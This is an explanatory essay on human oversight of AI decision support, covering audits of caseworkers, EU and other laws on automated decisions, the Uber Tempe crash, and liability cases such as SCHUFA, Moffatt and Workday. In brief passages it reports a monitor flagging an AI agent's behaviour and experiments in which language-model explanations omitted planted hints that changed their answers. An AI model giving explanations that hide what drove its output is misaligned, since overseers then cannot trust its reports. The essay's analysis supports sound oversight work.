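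In one scenario, a government database supplies out-of-date information about a claimant. Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts and recommends refusal. The caseworker trusts the tool because she thinks it simply implements the law. She may also be short of time, and if she disagrees, she may have to justify her decision in writing to quality staff, who check whether caseworkers had good reason to depart from the tool's advice. So she accepts the recommendation, and the claimant loses the benefit.

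The claimant can complain, but the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's impact assessment noted that nobody tracked error metrics, and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff also handle each complaint separately, nobody will notice that twenty people had the same problem, and nobody will ask the developer to fix it.

This failure is hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues did not observe it. Their eight participants came from the city's administration, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups, and none was a caseworker. Still, the scenario illustrates a common mistake in quality control, which is to check only overrides. This gives staff a reason to agree, and the office never examines the errors they let through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements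 and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The audit is the better idea, because caseworkers who have to write 9,510 reasons for agreeing will soon reuse the same text.

### Monitoring and incident reports under EU law

The AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires a deployer, such as the benefits office, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and send the provider relevant information. If the office has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national authority and suspend use.

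Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

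A single wrong refusal probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, but a pattern of wrongly refusing disabled claimants might. An office that never compares error rates between groups may not notice the pattern, so nobody would report it.

The high-risk obligations for areas such as benefits and credit were due to start in August 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The monitoring and reporting duties concern high-risk systems, so in practice they should follow the same dates. The paper observes that if anything settles whether the human fallback is real before late 2027, it will have to be a contract. The benefits office could use its contract to demand error logs, test claims and advance notice of every software update.

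### When to stop, and when to start again

An organisation can detect a problem and begin reviewing it quickly but still be slow to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which an OpenAI monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began.

The benefits office can save time by agreeing in advance which results would make it switch off the labels. Suppose its caseworkers normally catch 60% of seeded errors, and it decides to switch the labels off if they catch fewer than half in any month. With 200 seeded errors a month, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in fifty years. With 20, chance would trigger it about one month in eight. The rule would also miss a real drop to 40% about a quarter of the time. After a bad month, a small office could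 plant another batch of errors at once and have a second person check every refusal until the results are in.

A director who championed the system will be tempted to wait for next month's results before acting on bad figures. The office should therefore send the figures at the same time to the caseworkers and to a quality team with no targets for clearing claims, and let that team switch off the labels without the director's permission. A sudden surge of flagged cases should also count as a trigger. If reviewers can handle 50 cases a week and 5,000 arrive at once, the last claimant will wait almost two years.

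At EU airports, a screener whose score on the fake threats falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. The benefits office could apply the same principle to the labels. Before switching them back on, it should identify what went wrong, test the repaired system on recent claims, and plant errors that the caseworkers haven't seen before. It should also reopen the decisions it made while the fault lasted, because the people it wrongly refused are still without their money.

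The quality team could require the lower end of the interval for the catch rate to be above 50%. Caseworkers who catch 120 of 200 seeded errors would pass, because their interval starts at 53%. A small office that catches 12 of 20 would fail despite having the same 60% catch rate. It would need to catch at least 15 to pass.

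## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

The main laws on human review mostly depend on whether a person took part in the decision and had the power to change it, and some of them stop applying if both are true. They don't require a benefits office, for example, to measure what share of errors its caseworkers catch, though it could do this by planting errors.

### When a score is already a decision

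Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Although the article is worded as a right, it works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

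There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to exempt decision support, since a person always makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, made this argument in a case brought by a woman known in court as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

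The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) disagreed in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, and the Court took them in turn:

1. **There is a decision.** The Court read this word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. **It rests solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring met this condition. Any loan officer became involved only after the score existed.
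3. **It has a legal or similarly significant effect.** The German court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases".

If a lender draws strongly on a score, the score is itself the automated decision, even though someone at the bank still has to refuse the loan.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had calculated the score. The bank might have that duty but couldn't fulfil it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

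As a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because lenders were found to draw strongly on it. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's usual cut-off. A bank that refuses 980 of them is drawing strongly on the score, while one that reads their payslips and refuses 600 probably isn't. The judgment gives no percentage for the cases in between. A scoring company's duties therefore depend on what its customers do with its scores, which it may not know.

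A high rate of agreement with a system is also ambiguous evidence. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in EU institutions, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. In the benefits office, where 95% of the labels are right, a perfect caseworker would agree with 95% of them, and a careless one with nearly all. The VioGén figure suggests that the system had a lot of influence, but it doesn't show how many of its errors the police missed.

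### A signature as a way out

According to commentary on SCHUFA published by Mondaq, a legal news service, the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person at the bank really decides. That person's involvement has to include real reflection and can't be merely "pretended".

Article 22 gives a bank a reason to add a human reviewer at the end of the process. If the reviewer considers each case properly, the applicant gets a human decision and does not need Article 22's protection. If the reviewer just follows the score, the bank is breaking the law, but the applicant will struggle to prove it from a refusal letter signed by a person.

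The EDPS suggests that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume the decisions are automated and apply effective oversight accordingly. This would put the burden on the organisation that knows how its staff work. However, the EDPS states that its paper does not interpret the law, so the presumption is only advice.

The benefits office differs from the SCHUFA case in that it produces its own labels, so it can't blame another company for a lack of information. It would still have to show that its caseworkers' involvement was real, or point to a law that authorises automated refusals.

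Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from its general ban and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which opposes the idea. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. The Council agreed its position in October 2026, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

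### What the applicant may find out

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the agency hadn't provided it.

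In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that this information must describe the procedure and principles the agency actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

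Changing an input and running the model again would provide this. Bilodeau and colleagues proposed that method as an alternative to feature attribution. If the benefits office told a claimant that it would have paid her had her March income been €140 lower, she would know to send in the receipt for her repaid travel expenses.

A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

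Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. When a deployer makes a significant decision based on output from most kinds of high-risk system, the person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decision support, so it still applies when a caseworker signs the decision.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and identify any others that the deployer should carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

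As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these measures must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

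A provider can easily build an override button, but the rest of the list depends much more on the reviewer and her working conditions. The clause on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only awareness. Skitka's students knew that their flight aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A caseworker who has just learned about automation bias could still miss the same wrong labels.

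Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article doesn't set a maximum caseload or a minimum review time, though one could argue that an overseer without enough time lacks the necessary support.

The EDPS gives the example of Polish job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A job centre like this would probably fail Article 26's requirements for training and support, even if its rules allowed every adviser to override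 the algorithm.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a facial-recognition search of a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check is deemed disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained, so the exception could remove much of the protection the rule provides.

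The EDPS describes two ways to organise such a check. One person can review the other's decision, or each can assess the case without knowing the other's conclusion. The word "separately" in Article 14 points to independent checks, but explicitly hiding the first person's answer from the second would be safer.

Even two independent checks might not have prevented Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, because both reviewers could have seen the same resemblance that produced the software's false match. The city's settlement with him addresses this problem more directly by requiring police to have other evidence before they hold a line-up.

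### Dates for the high-risk rules

The EU's Digital Omnibus package postponed these obligations to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), a Greek news report, attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards and other support in place first. The standards matter for human review because Article 14 sets no threshold for effective oversight.

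The EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The part still under negotiation covers data protection, cookies and incident reporting, so it is unlikely to change these dates.

The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. InfoCom reports that AI functions that assist a user or optimise performance won't automatically fall under the high-risk obligations. Article 14 may therefore not apply to some decision support built into products.

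### Britain, Canada and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted most of the ban in the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, though tighter limits apply to those that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

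Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers may issue regulations on which cases qualify. Signing off labels without reading them presumably wouldn't qualify. A caseworker who opens and considers every file probably would be meaningfully involved, even if she misses most of the wrong labels.

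Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist or replace officials' judgement. It sorts them into four levels by the impact of the decision and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two levels.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but not to have a person review the refusal. A 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI where practicable, and to train and assess the people who operate it. Agencies can waive these requirements in some circumstances.

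Washington State's facial-recognition law requires "meaningful human review" of significant government decisions, by trained people with authority to alter them. California's privacy regulations contain a more detailed test. From January 2027, their rules on automated decisions will cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making on matters such as loans, housing and jobs. A business falls outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

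| Rule | Must a person take part? | Must she have authority? | Must anyone show that she catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies; then on request | Yes, in effect | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, as overseer | Yes | No, but she must be able to detect anomalies |
| UK Act | Usually only on request | Probably, if involvement is to be "meaningful" | No |
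| Canadian directive, upper two levels | Yes | Yes, she makes the final decision | No |
| US federal memo, high-impact AI | Where practicable | Not spelled out | Partly, since operators need assessment |
| Washington, facial recognition | Yes, for significant decisions | Yes | No |
| California privacy regulations | No, but the rules don't apply if she does | Yes, for that exemption | No, but she must analyse the output |

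An office could satisfy most of these rules with caseworkers who read every file and have full authority to object but miss four out of five wrong labels.

Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, identifies a related problem in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. Canada and Washington require tests of the algorithm for bias or error, and the EU's draft AI Act, as it stood when she wrote, also concentrated on the algorithm. But when a person makes the decision, its accuracy and fairness also depend on how that person uses the output.

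Gillis and her co-authors used a formal model to show that hiding a characteristic such as sex from an algorithm can increase unequal treatment if the human decision-maker is biased. For example, a loan officer who wrongly believes that women default more often might mentally lower a woman's score if the officer knows the algorithm ignored sex. The officer would have less reason to do so if the algorithm had already taken sex into account. A regulator that tested only the algorithm would miss the effect of the officer's bias.

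Legislators have some reasons not to set a minimum catch rate. The right figure would differ between cancer scans and parking permits, and nobody can measure the rate where the correct decision never becomes known, as with a refused loan. A law could instead require organisations to test how well their reviewers do wherever possible and publish the results. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux that includes publishing such tests, and also recommends regular external audits of how far operators rely on a system's output.

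### The assumptions behind the rules

Most of the EDPS paper lists assumptions that make human oversight look more reliable than it is. Some concern the technology, such as the assumption that a system will hand control to a person in unusual cases. A system can do this only if its designers have given it a way to recognise such cases. Others concern the reviewer, who may not know what she is supposed to do or may fear the consequences of overriding the system.

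Human oversight may also fail to make up for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch these errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations. An organisation that expects its reviewers to catch everything may also test the system less thoroughly before using it.

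The EDPS also questions whether explanations help. In a 2021 experiment it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations. A provider that adds such explanations to satisfy Article 14 could therefore make its users worse at spotting errors.

The EDPS chose the paper's cases to illustrate its points, and most are known failures. They show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often. That possibility is still a problem for laws that treat a reviewer's presence or authority as sufficient, because it is sufficient only if these assumptions hold.

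### Being heard

A defender of these laws can reply that they were never meant only to catch errors. Scoring, as the CJEU describes it, places a person in a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as others in the group have. She may want to object that she is different. A reviewer who listens, understands the objection and can act on it respects her dignity by treating her as an individual with reasons of her own. The GDPR's rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest a decision fit this purpose well.

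The argument holds even if human review doesn't produce better results. We give a defendant a trial even when the evidence against him is overwhelming, and we would think it wrong to skip the trial because a program could predict the verdict. Likewise, a claimant gets something of value when an official hears her before refusing her claim, even if a program would have refused it too.

But this argument supports having a person who listens, and a reviewer may never hear from the claimant. A caseworker who signs 500 claims a month will speak to few of the claimants. If she spends 20 seconds on a file and the letter says that "a caseworker has reviewed your claim", the office has misled the claimant, which is disrespectful. An office could test whether its hearings are real by sampling them and checking whether its replies address what the claimants said and whether any decisions changed as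 a result.

Wrong decisions also harm people's dignity. One caseworker in the earlier calculation added 175 errors a month by overriding too many correct labels. It would be hard to convince the people affected that having a human decide was worth those errors.

The office may be able to avoid this trade-off by offering a conversation to everyone it is about to refuse. If the system labels 2,000 claims "refuse" each month and each conversation takes 15 minutes, the conversations would use at most 500 of the caseworkers' 3,200 hours. Some claimants would mention facts missing from the file, such as the repaid travel expenses, which might also improve accuracy. Others would rather not discuss their debts with an official, and the office should let them decline.

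## Who is liable when the safeguards fail?

When an AI error gets past every safeguard, the operator is the easiest person to blame. She signed the decision when she could have changed it, and anyone can see that without understanding the software. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure she had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

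One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that many accounts left out the other causes.

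### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

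| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
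| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Chiodo and colleagues say the car first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact, but at that point it still had a workable plan to avoid her.

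Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been. She was walking steadily across the road, but the system treated her as a series of new objects, most of which it predicted would stay still. Uber, whose cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, also hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, though it trained its operators to watch for them.

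Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the car gave her no alert when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled them during tests to avoid radar interference. In a later reconstruction, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

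Vasquez could have prevented the death, so hers isn't a pure case of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put it. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

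But her employer had made this kind of failure likely. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The company had no manager whose only job was safety.

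The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo's emergency braking, and removed the one-second pause. When it simulated the crash with updated software, the car braked in time.

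Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk, a county attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In her letter (Polk, 2019), she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

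Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) describes the hearing. Vasquez's lawyer argued that such a crash was inevitable with only one person in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at, saying she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone.

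Chiodo and colleagues write that Vasquez bore both criminal and civil liability and that Uber escaped both. They are right about criminal liability, but Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but it leaves no ruling on what the company should have done.

### What a claimant has to prove

A person harmed by an AI error often has no contract with anyone responsible. Without one, her main route to compensation in England and other common-law countries is a claim in negligence, which makes people liable for failing to take reasonable care. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was foreseeable.

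Few AI cases have reached the English courts. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of lawyers, released its view of how judges would decide such cases, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*, explains how the taskforce would treat each party, often using radiology as an example.

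A radiologist who reads a scan owes the patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI. A court would decide whether she breached it by asking whether a reasonable body of radiologists would have acted as she did. The taskforce thinks she would probably be negligent if she did not oversee the AI's output at all. She might also be negligent for using an unsuitable system, or for not using one that would have found the cancer. A&O Shearman expects this last kind of liability only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome.

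The hospital, as the deployer, is liable for its employees' negligence. It also has a duty to protect its patients that it can't delegate. The taskforce concludes that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it had bought, even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

The provider of a narrow tool, such as one for reading scans, may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. On this reasoning, a provider can't safely rely on a human reviewer to catch errors it knows the reviewer will probably miss. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, because it can't foresee every use. A&O Shearman describes the companies that build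 applications on such models as a "squeezed middle", since they may face claims from customers without being able to pass the cost on to their suppliers.

The taskforce also suggests that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it issues updates to fix known risks. This seems to reward developers that don't issue them, but A&O Shearman thinks the danger is small, because withholding a fix makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach.

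According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce believes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Providers therefore have a reason to put a human reviewer at the end of the process, whether or not that reviewer catches any errors. If courts applied the test of how easily reviewers can detect errors, providers would benefit less from doing this.

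A negligence claim is less useful to someone wrongly refused a state benefit. English courts have been reluctant to let claimants sue over such decisions because the benefits system has its own appeals process.

### Would a careful reviewer have caught the error?

To prove causation, a claimant usually has to show a more than 50% chance that she would have avoided the loss if the breach hadn't happened. This test produces odd results when the breach is a missing human check.

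Suppose a hospital carelessly stops having radiologists check the scans that an AI clears, and the AI's errors harm 100 patients. If a competent check would have caught 40% of those errors, it probably wouldn't have helped any one patient, so on those figures alone all 100 would lose their claims, even though the carelessness harmed 40 of them. If the check would have caught 60%, all 100 could win, including the 40 whose cancers the radiologist would have missed anyway. A court would also consider how visible the cancer was on each scan, which is a better guide than the average to whether a check would have caught it.

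Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors would give the court better evidence, but the results could hurt the organisation that collects them. A hospital that knows its radiologists catch only 20% of the AI's errors will struggle to argue that it relied on them reasonably, so its lawyers might prefer not to measure. According to the taskforce's analysis, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty, which reduces the incentive to avoid measuring.

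When nobody can establish what would have happened, courts occasionally relax the test. In the *Fairchild* case of 2002, workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Scientists couldn't determine which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have so far limited this exception to personal injury, though the taskforce notes that some lawyers want to extend it.

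### How an explanation can shift the blame

An explanation that helps a reviewer catch errors also makes it easier to blame her for missing them. If an AI cites "March payslip, page 6" for a figure and the caseworker never opens that page, a critic can point to what she failed to do. If it gives only a risk score of 78, she has nothing to check, and the people who chose to use that score bear more of the responsibility. This division is fair if she had time to open the file, but if she had two minutes for a claim with forty page references, the explanation would mostly serve as evidence against her.

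Opacity strengthens the claimant's argument that a reviewer couldn't have detected the error, so the provider should have. But it also makes it harder for her to prove what caused the output. A language model's own explanation won't settle this, because such explanations often omit what changed the answer, as the experiments with planted hints found. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. This requires someone to have kept the original input and the version of the system that processed it.

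### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Juries often decide negligence cases in the United States, so doctors there have reason to care how laypeople judge their use of AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if he followed AI advice to give standard care. Rejecting AI advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, didn't protect him in the same way.

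Radiologists face a starker version of this problem. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
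| No AI | about 56% | about 65% |
| AI also missed it | about 50% | about 64% |
| AI found it | about 73% | about 79% |

A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to act on every flag. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and half of the flags are false alarms. Using her own judgement, she could dismiss 40 of the 50 false alarms but would also dismiss two real cancers. The 40 patients she spared from unnecessary tests are unlikely to hear of it, while the two whose cancers she missed could show a jury the flags she dismissed. She might still be right to follow every flag, since missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an extra test, but the threat of a lawsuit would push her to follow them even if it weren't much worse.

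The reviewer has little comparable incentive to search harder when the AI finds nothing, because participants judged her no more harshly when the AI had made the same mistake. Yet reviewers have the most trouble noticing the AI's errors on these scans.

When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, support for the patient with the brain bleed fell from about 73% to 49%. A hospital that keeps good error statistics could therefore help defend a radiologist who reasonably overrode the AI. But the participants read short written cases, heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate together, so the percentages don't predict how often real juries would find a doctor liable.

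### Europe's new rules for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software now counts as a product, including AI that people use online, unless it is free and open-source and was developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Britain's Consumer Protection Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing this.

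If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of the defect.

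Another presumption, particularly suited to opaque AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court then presumes a defect, or its link to the claimant's harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and has a better chance of doing so if it can explain its system.

The directive also prevents a provider from reducing what it owes the victim by blaming the reviewer. If a defective AI and a careless radiologist both contributed to an injury, the patient can claim full compensation from the provider. The provider may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. Only the injured person's fault can reduce the claim.

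These rules wouldn't help most people whom the benefits office wrongly refuses. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It also applies mainly to those who make or import a product, so an office that only uses one isn't usually liable.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The deadline matters because a person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. If her country is late, its courts can interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording permits, but they can't rewrite the law.

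The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those against deployers. It would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses or discrimination claims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

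The withdrawal probably made only a limited difference to people affected by decision support. The proposal's preamble excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI had only given information or advice, on the grounds that such harm could be traced to the human. A wrongly refused claimant therefore probably could not have used the directive if a caseworker had signed the decision, even if the caseworker had simply followed the label.

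### Blaming the AI or the user

A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person, such as the operator, was partly at fault.

Some defendants blame the person who believed the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and pointed out that another page on the site gave the correct rule. A Canadian tribunal saw no reason why he should have known which part of the website to trust, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The sum was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning fits many AI tools, because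 a company that offers a tool to save people from looking up answers can't fairly blame them for not checking.

The English taskforce would give disclaimers more weight. It thinks a company is less likely to be responsible for a chatbot's false statement if the company clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. Even then, the company may have made implied claims about how it developed or tested the tool.

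*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a provider can be liable for decisions its customers formally make. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions.

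In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley v. Workday proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that the software rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is traditionally an employer's job. The judge contrasted this with a simple tool such as a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the decision. An AI that only gathered evidence would be closer to the spreadsheet. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

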